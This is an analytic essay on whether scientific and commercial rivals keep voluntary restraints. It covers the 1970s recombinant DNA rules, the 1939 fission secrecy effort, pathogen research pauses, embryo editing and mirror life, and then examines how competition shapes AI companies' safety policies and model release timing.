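The bills' failure also left private research outside the NIH guidelines. The rules governed "NIH-supported" research, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*. Wald pointed out that university scientists could escape the rules too by accepting private funding.

The two-laboratory game shows how this could affect a university. Suppose that proceeding alone earns 4 points and waiting alone earns 0, and that a funder takes 2 points from a university that proceeds but nothing from a company. The university waits, because proceeding would earn it less whatever the company did. Knowing this, the company proceeds and earns 4 points. The university would be better off if the rule also covered the company. It would even be better off with no rule at all, since it would then get 1 point instead of 0.

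In practice the gap was smaller, if the companies were telling the truth. A Chemical & Engineering News article kept with *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) reported that every company the magazine contacted said it followed the guidelines voluntarily. One of them, the drug company Upjohn, had been working with recombinant DNA for about a year. These companies had reason to look careful while Congress was considering a law, and the NIH had no power to inspect them. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, an official of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union called the guidelines ludicrous as protection for industrial workers.

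That same month a federal interagency committee recommended a law to cover private research. After Congress failed to pass one, relaxing the guidelines was the only way left to reduce the difference between the rules for universities and those for companies. Universities therefore had a competitive reason to want looser rules, but this does not show that the NIH loosened them for that reason.

### The first revision

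By June 1978 the NIH was considering lower containment levels for work with certain viruses. It also proposed to let university safety committees give preliminary approval, so scientists could begin experiments before the NIH had reviewed them. Harvard's safety officer welcomed the change and called the old system "a phenomenal waste of time and paper". But an NIH official, Daphne Kamely, said it was difficult, if not impossible, to stop research that had already begun.

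Susan Wright, a historian of science at Michigan, later argued that competition between countries and between firms drove the relaxation of the rules. She made this argument in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), an essay first printed in 1996 that compares the United States with Britain. In 1976, as an untenured assistant professor, she had led the opposition to Michigan's laboratories, writing to scientists across the country and cycling around Ann Arbor to organise petitions. She therefore knew the debate in detail, but also had a stake in how historians would judge it.

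Those who defend the relaxation reply that scientists had learned the danger was smaller than they had feared. Roy Curtiss, who had developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* for these experiments, warned in 1976 that his strain did not justify less caution, because too much information was missing. In April 1977 he told the NIH that he now saw no danger to people from foreign DNA in the approved bacteria, except perhaps to a very careless laboratory worker. Many other scientists testified that they had exaggerated the hazard at first.

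King objected that the NIH was "weakening the guidelines without any scientific criteria whatsoever", and noted that it had no programme for measuring the risk. He also said that the NIH's director had told a meeting that he wanted the changes approved before any law took effect. For that reason, Pamela Lippe of the environmental group Friends of the Earth thought the proposals were purely political. An NIH spokesman answered that the proposals dated from a year earlier, before anyone had drafted the current bills.

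If King reported the director accurately, the NIH was worried about losing control of the rules to Congress. That is a political motive, but not the fear of foreign or commercial rivals that Wright's argument requires. New opinions about the hazard better explain what the NIH proposed, while the prospect of a law may explain why it wanted to act quickly.

The NIH was slow to revise its guidelines on gene splicing, and the new version took effect only in January 1979. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, discusses the delay in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director from 1975 to 1981. Walters mainly blames the lack of a clear procedure for changing the 1976 guidelines, which made any proposed revision look like a violation. He also thinks the Secretary and members of Congress may have slowed the process. By early 1979 even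 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, worried that the NIH was not relaxing the rules fast enough. This slow pace is some evidence against the idea that fear of rivals was driving the NIH in those years.

### Evidence from a mouse virus

The NIH ran one direct test of the danger. Its scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, then gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or injection. The bacteria did not infect the mice. The researchers had to work in a P4 laboratory and did not publish until 1979. Fredrickson writes that the early restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to measure the risks.

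In 1979 Wallace Rowe, who had helped lead the polyoma work, and Allan Campbell of Stanford proposed to exempt most experiments in K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The guidelines of January 1980 stopped slightly short of this, allowing most such experiments at P1, the lowest containment level, as long as the scientist registered them with the local safety committee. Wright's book *Molecular Politics* identifies the Rowe-Campbell proposal as the first move toward dismantling the NIH's controls.

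New evidence explains this step fairly well. The proposal concerned the bacterium scientists had studied most, and one of the proposal's sponsors had just tested that bacterium himself. But K-12 was also the strain most laboratories wanted to use, and Genentech had announced its human insulin only months before, so relaxing the rules for K-12 helped the competitors more than relaxing any others would have. One experiment with one virus also could not show that every gene was harmless.

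The later safety record Berg reviewed suggests the officials were right to relax the rules, but they could still have acted partly from fear of falling behind.

### Commercial production and the end of the controls

Commercial interests are easier to see from 1980, when companies began to move from experiments to manufacturing. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted their plans to the NIH's advisory committee, which drew up safety standards for large-scale production. The committee had previously met in public, but now had to decide whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets. According to Walters, Fredrickson was satisfied that the committee had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory.

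The polyoma experiment could not by itself show that growing bacteria in factory tanks was safe, so competition explains this step better than it explains the change to the rules for K-12. Still, the committee was adding supervision that companies had no legal duty to accept, which also filled part of the gap Congress had left. Fredrickson meant the arrangement to last only until other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, were ready to take over.

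Fredrickson's memoir gives Wright's argument some support. He says he aimed to win public acceptance of the technology while keeping the science moving cautiously forward, but he also writes that he and his colleagues had acted to preserve the country's "capacity for preeminence in biomedical research". The director of an agency that both funded and regulated the research evidently cared about the country's standing in the field. However, he wrote this some 20 years later, and the memoir does not connect that concern to any particular change in the rules.

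In 1980 and 1981 the NIH received proposals to abolish the advisory committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Some of the scientists who had organised the Asilomar conference supported these proposals. Their change of mind is hard to explain by competition alone, because they had accepted the moratorium when they were among the leaders of the field. They now thought the danger had been small. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the committee but relaxed the rules further. By about 1982 the NIH had left most of the remaining supervision to local institutions.

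### Why Britain matters to the argument

Britain set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1976 on the advice of a government working party, with members from trade unions and the public as well as from science and industry. From 1978 the law required public and private laboratories to notify the authorities of their experiments, so British rules did not have the American gap for private companies. Yet Britain also relaxed its controls, and Walters writes that several industrial countries seem to have done so roughly in parallel.

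Peculiarities of American politics, such as Harvard's lobbying or the quarrel over preemption, are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wright's argument explains the parallel well, because a government that expects its scientists and companies to lose ground under stricter rules has a reason to match its rivals' rules. But scientists in both countries used the same bacteria and read the same journals, so new evidence would also have reached both governments at about the same time. Timing alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Wright's would be better supported by papers in which officials cited another country's looser rules as a reason for changing their own.

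Walters estimates that the Asilomar conference and the NIH's rules delayed research by two or three years at most. Other countries also had controls and loosened them at about the same time, so American laboratories probably fell behind foreign rivals by less than that.

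## Has restraint among rivals held in other fields?

The gene-splicing moratorium seems to have held, but under unusually favourable conditions. Rivals in four other fields have also been asked to hold back: physicists studying nuclear fission in 1939, virologists making influenza viruses more transmissible, scientists able to edit human embryos, and biologists who hoped to build "mirror" bacteria. The outcomes are easier to compare by looking at who could do the work in each field, what a winner gained, who could punish a defector and whether anyone would notice one.

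### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 physicists and chemists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and had no job, had been worrying about such a reaction for five years. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history, describes how Szilard tried to stop his colleagues from publishing what they found.

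On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. He suggested that physicists might have to keep some results out of print, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. Fermi said he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. Joliot's group learned that it had a formidable competitor and had no sign that he would hold back. Only these two groups were testing whether fission released neutrons, but both believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to do so.

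No cable came for weeks, and in March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to have the journal delay printing. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority.

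Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released in each split, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's colleagues, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

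The plan won support quickly. Two leading British physicists backed it, a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that anyone could make a bomb this way. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's friends, wrote to Britain that the Americans were willing to wait but might lose out if scientists elsewhere published first. The Americans were in a stag hunt, and would hold back if they were confident enough that the others would.

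Joliot's group lacked that confidence. It replied around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the discovery by the Washington group. In fact, the Washington group had seen a different and harmless kind of neutron. Szilard explained the error, but Joliot answered that he thought it best to publish.

The Paris physicists later recalled other reasons. They expected that rivals who published would eclipse them, and they feared losing the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Competition was one of several motives. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the group thought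 that a bomb was many years away and that manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. Much of this testimony dates from the 1960s, but scientists defending their conduct would have little reason to invent a fear of losing money.

Nobody could punish the Paris group, and its refusal alone ended the plan. On 7 April it sent *Nature* an estimate that each split releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Columbia physicists released their own papers. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Some of them alerted the British and German governments, which began to support research.

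After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States hardly changed their publishing habits. Szilard held back a paper in February 1940 and proposed paying young physicists who did the same, since giving up a publication was a real sacrifice for someone without a reputation. The government committee on uranium did almost nothing. In April an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

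That spring Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, a figure that reactor designers needed. When Szilard asked him to keep it secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after a senior colleague at Columbia made the same request. German scientists later got the figure wrong and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks that if Fermi had published, the war might conceivably have gone differently.

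In June two Berkeley physicists published a revealing paper because they had not seen its connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors with a new plan, under which they would send him any paper related to fission and his committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

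Breit's plan protected researchers' priority, but that alone cannot explain its success, because the plan that failed in 1939 had protected it too. The war had changed opinions. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed cooperation only from journal editors in one country, whereas Szilard had needed it from every competing laboratory in four countries. Both conditions changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

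### Influenza and other pathogens

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. They wanted to know whether the natural virus might do the same. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would misuse the results. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work to allow time for public discussion. The pause lasted a year, and no breach came to light. The researchers then ended it, except for laboratories in the United States and US-funded laboratories abroad, which were to wait until the US government had settled its rules.

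The leaders of the field gave up little by pausing, because they had already finished the studies that caused the dispute. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out details but later withdrew its objection, and both papers appeared during the pause. A rival who broke the pause could not have taken priority from either group. The work also required specialised laboratories that depended heavily on public money, so anyone who broke the pause would have found it hard to publish without angering a funder.

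The funder itself imposed the next halt. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible. It resumed funding in December 2017, with a new system for reviewing proposals. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the halt treated all applicants for federal money alike but did not cover research that private or foreign sponsors paid for.

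President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order that suspended federal funding for what the government calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order also called for a new policy. In May and June, NIH issued notices carrying out the order, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The United States Government (2026) replaced the oversight policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 with a new one dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. A project that might result in a dangerous gain of function can receive money if a national review body finds that it falls outside the ban. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules may lose current funding and any new federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government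 may also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the institution, which gives universities a reason to monitor their staff.

The new policy partly closes the gap that let university scientists escape the NIH guidelines by taking private money. Any institution that receives federal life-science funding must look for such research funded by other sponsors and report it every year, though the policy only encourages it to stop the work. Companies that take no federal money remain outside the rules. The government advises them to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future funding. It concedes in a footnote that stopping everyone would require a new law.

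Enforcement depends largely on what researchers declare about their own work. When researchers declare that a project is not covered, the review body may audit up to a quarter of those declarations. If audits were the only way to catch a false declaration, a violator would face at most a one-in-four chance of a penalty. In the original two-laboratory game, where a laboratory gains 1 point by proceeding, the penalty would then have to exceed 4 points, rather than 1, to make waiting the better choice. Losing federal money for five years could easily be that harmful to a university, but it would matter less to a laboratory with rich private backers.

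The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and gives institutions until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension of borderline projects continues until the agencies have issued guidance and the new reviews are in place. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposes replacing the agency's current recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards.

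Scientists disagree about the July policy. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, which could make violations harder to spot. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

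Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns for tighter rules, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he interprets it as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In a later essay, *Headwinds and harm*, he describes resistance from researchers as the one constant since 2011. Those researchers may be concerned about their grants or may sincerely believe that the work saves lives.

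American funding rules do not bind other countries. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, found no comprehensive global framework for the risks of bioengineering. They also describe an accident that shows how little outsiders may see. In 2016 a graduate student at Washington University was working alone in a high-containment laboratory on a vaccine for a mosquito-borne virus when she pricked her finger with a needle. She reported it only after she fell ill and was diagnosed.

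### Heritable genome editing

An edit to an embryo's genes can pass to the child's descendants. The gene-editing method CRISPR made such edits cheap and fairly easy, so by 2015 many laboratories and fertility clinics had most of the skills needed. That December, the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They allowed laboratory research to continue. Their statement had no legal force, and they had no way to detect or punish anyone who ignored it.

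In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent the father from infecting the child.

There is some evidence that rivalry influenced He Jiankui. In a 2017 ethics statement, his team described the pursuit of gene-editing applications as increasingly competitive, hoped to stand out in it, and expected their work to surpass the invention of in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize. Because the statement predates the births and the scandal, it is fairly good evidence, but it names no rival close to doing the same thing. He said he wanted to help families affected by HIV and to set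 an example, while the Chinese court that convicted him concluded that he sought fame and profit. Like Martin Cline in 1980, he may have wanted to be first without having a close rival.

Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies, or of the pregnancy, before he announced the births, but none of them warned the public. They had no obvious authority to report him to. David Baltimore called the episode a failure of self-regulation and blamed a lack of transparency.

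The penalties all came from China, after the fact. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has prevented the country's drug regulator from considering applications for trials involving edited embryos, but no international body can stop a scientist who moves to a more permissive country.

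For years after He's arrest, no other scientist announced such a birth. The summit's standard, his prison sentence, the risk to the children and the lack of paying customers may each have deterred others. In 2019, Paul Berg and other scientists called for governments to adopt a formal moratorium.

Companies changed the incentives in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco firm, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe, and Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio also entered the field. The founders said safety research would come first. But a company eventually needs something to sell, and each one has to consider that another may have a product sooner. That May, three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Most of their members treat patients by making genetic changes that the patients' children do not inherit,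 so they would have little to gain from edited babies, and a scandal over such births might damage their business.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which have the same parts but differ in shape like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune defences recognise invaders largely by their shape, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Glickstein and four colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

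Biologists recently regarded creating mirror bacteria as an attractive goal. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They chose mirror bacteria, which might produce long-lasting drugs. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no specialist in immunity or infectious disease attended. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the foundation gave a team $3 million that year to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and German agencies also funded mirror biology.

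The doubts began outside the project. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied biological risks with money from the charity Open Philanthropy, became alarmed, and in 2022 he asked David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to find a mistake in his reasoning. Relman could not, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The group included Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who had shared the 2019 grant.

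The attempt to disprove the danger of mirror organisms failed, and that December 38 scientists publicly called for a halt. They wanted nobody to create the organisms unless strong new evidence showed they were safe. Zadeh notes in *The Doomsday Organism* that the group included two Nobel laureates and published a 299-page technical report to support its case. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror organisms.

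The scientists who had hoped to build mirror life gave up that goal but could continue most of their work. Glass had spent much of the previous 20 years on synthetic cells and was horrified that this work might lead to mirror life, but he could go on making ordinary cells. The warning also left chemists free to make mirror-image molecules for drugs. The gene-splicing moratorium had likewise let researchers continue most of their work.

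Funders and governments then joined in. Ornes reports that UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other charities refused to fund work leading to a mirror microbe. The US policy of July 2026 classes creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so a laboratory that attempted it would risk its federal funding.

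Some scientists reject the warning. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin said that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and were unlikely to survive well. Others point out that the immune system can already recognise certain sugars in both left-handed and right-handed forms. The warning's predictions have not been tested on a mirror bacterium, and testing them would require creating the organism it warns against.

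Researchers disagree more sharply about where to stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the structures that build proteins in a cell, because she thinks the path from there to a living mirror cell would be fairly short. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, thinks the ribosomes are worth developing because they could produce useful drugs more efficiently. He sees a wide gap between a ribosome and an organism, and he may be right, though his position also suits his research.

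If Adamala is right, however, laboratories competing only to make drugs could come close to building a mirror cell, and the last step would then be much more tempting. Glass told Zadeh he could imagine a future drug company building mirror life and assuring everyone that it could contain the organisms. He does not believe anyone can contain them perfectly.

### Stopping before anyone depends on the work

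The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues that the decade or more before anyone could build a mirror bacterium gives governments time to prepare safeguards. The argument is appealing because nobody yet sells mirror bacteria or employs staff to make them, so a scientist who gives up the idea now loses some grants and a research goal. By 2045, a company might have to abandon a factory to do the same.

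The physicists of 1939 are the main evidence against expecting restraint to be easier when rivals have little invested. Fission was only a few months old, and nobody had built a career or a business on it. But the next important result was weeks away, and the Paris group already hoped for money from nuclear power. Waiting was hard because these rewards seemed so close, not because of how much anyone had invested. The influenza researchers had whole careers at stake and still paused, partly because the leaders had already secured their results.

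People also find it harder to agree about a danger that is far off. Ellington questioned the value of raising the alarm about mirror life so far in advance. Szilard met the same response in 1935, when he first proposed that physicists keep their nuclear research secret. He predicted that action would seem premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

### The four cases compared

| | Nuclear fission | Pathogen research | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
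|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work? | A few physics laboratories; two did the key experiment of early 1939 | A small number of specialised laboratories | Many laboratories and clinics | Nobody yet |
| What did a winner gain? | Priority and money for nuclear power | Papers and grants, though the leaders of 2012 already had their results | Fame, and later perhaps a business | Fame, and perhaps new drugs |
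| Who could punish a defector? | Nobody in 1939; journal editors could refuse papers in 1940 | Public funders | No international body; Chinese courts after the births | Some funders, including the US government since 2026 |
| Could others see a defection? | Yes, but only once the result was in print | Usually, if the researcher used public money or published | Some colleagues knew, but the public did not | Probably, if the work needed large grants |
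| What happened? | The 1939 plan failed; American censorship held in 1940 | The 2012 pause held, and funding halts followed | He broke the standard in 2018; companies entered in 2025 | Several would-be builders stopped; nobody has tested the commitments |

These four cases are too few and too well known to show how often restraint holds. Rivals who quietly agree to drop a project may leave no record, and a defector who never publishes may escape notice. The cases still rule out some simple explanations. Restraint does not always require a penalty, because the influenza researchers paused in 2012 before any funder ordered them to. Wide support is not enough either, because nearly everyone Szilard's friends approached in 1939 agreed to wait, and one refusal still ended the plan.

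Restraint seems to hold better when someone controls something that every competitor needs. Breit had such control through the journals and the US government has it through grants, whereas the organisers of the 2015 summit had nothing comparable. But this control doesn't extend beyond a country's borders or the research a funder pays for, and the war also helped Breit.

Reassurance about rivals would also have worked better on some scientists than on others. A letter from Fermi promising to wait might have changed Joliot's mind, but the same promise from every other gene editor would probably not have stopped He Jiankui, because their restraint left him free to be first.

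## How does rivalry affect AI companies' decisions to train and release models?

A frontier AI developer that holds back in 2026 may lose customers worth billions of dollars, whereas a biologist who held back in 1974 might have lost a paper to a rival. The developer's closest competitor may also be only weeks from releasing something better. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their own work in the second half of 2026 without waiting for the other to do the same.

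### What a company can lose by waiting

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent in three months. The blogger thezvi considered this a weak result in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. He thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI because people disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

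A lead in quality seldom lasts long. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at the top of the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was ahead. thezvi expected it to stay there at least until OpenAI's next models appeared, and noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released those by late November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A three-month delay can therefore erase a company's lead.

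Anthropic also has bills that a pause would not reduce. It has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of the contracts. In equal instalments, that would be between $5 billion and $7 billion every six weeks. The company can still use the chips to serve customers while it delays a training run, so a delay need not waste much of that money. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford to wait a few weeks, though it would find it hard to pay these bills if its revenue stopped growing.

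AI companies also competed to go public first. In June Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that the first company to list would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that safety concerns would delay his company's listing. Altman may have had other reasons too, but OpenAI let Anthropic go first. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record.

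Competition for staff can favour caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's latest delay, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose the company for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it works best when Anthropic is in the lead, though leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the recruiting tactic but thinks candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. He also objects that a company can set a good example from second place without pushing its rivals to go faster.

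Few university laboratories face these decisions, because most cannot afford to train a frontier model. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024. Academic groups still compete to publish papers and win grants, and they lose students and staff to companies that pay more. But if a university laboratory pauses its AI research, the companies will go on training frontier models. The laboratory can influence the pace more by finding flaws in the companies' models, though it often needs the companies to give it access.

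### Rivals in the written safety policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. When OpenAI published the April 2025 version, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

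The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's safeguards protect fewer people once anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But a second unsafe system can still add to the harm, for instance if it is cheaper or more people already use it. If every developer adopted such a clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them, though not quite to its own level. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

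Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, calls for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, and originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence over how the technology developed.

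This makes a pause least likely when the race is close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between teams, a leader who knows where its rivals stand also takes the most risk then. The change is still consistent with sincere concern for safety, since a pause by a company in second place might not slow the leader much.

Critics doubted that reasoning because of what followed. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that after dropping its last binding commitment, Anthropic raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's, filed to go public, and then warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to build. The order of events shows that the company had much to gain from continuing, but not that it changed its policy for that reason.

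Anthropic had also revised a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need the third level, without publishing that definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did specify which capabilities would require ASL-4, but Obsolete noted that the detailed warning tests the company had promised were still missing. Neither side mentioned a competitor in this exchange, so the episode is better evidence that a company can easily rewrite its own rules than that rivalry made it do so.

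### When a rival's launch changed the date

A company's policy describes what it might do under pressure. To find out what it did, researchers would ideally compare its planned and actual release dates, but companies seldom publish the planned dates.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that "we will pull up some releases". This is good evidence that rivalry affected OpenAI's planned release dates, because Altman wrote it at the time and mentioned the competitor. He did not say that OpenAI would test its models less.

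The evidence for shortened testing is weaker because it comes mainly from anonymous sources. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that the company was giving testers days for work that had previously taken months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the process and linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Both accounts may be true, since a company can use the time that automation saves to test more thoroughly or to release sooner.

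In 2024, unnamed OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that they had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o, released that May, into one week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. A spokeswoman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that OpenAI had cut corners. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests, but does not prove, that the conference influenced the timing.

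In the other case, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had finished its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in the meantime. Rivalry affected the release date, but partly by weakening a reason for caution, because releasing Claude would no longer speed up other developers as much.

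A company may delay a release despite competitive pressure. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg investigation. He still ordered more tests, though nobody knew how long they would take. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei, the main named source for this account, called the decision painful.

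Anthropic waited much longer with Mythos, a more powerful model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It had trained a model of this class by February 2026 but gave access only to a few partners, so that they could strengthen their defences, before releasing it to the public in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei, defending the company's record in October, described the four-month delay and also mentioned turning away companies controlled from China.

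Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, and only Anthropic knows exactly when the model was ready. But the company announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so outsiders can confirm about half of the delay. Its business did not obviously suffer in the meantime. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, about twice the first quarter's revenue.

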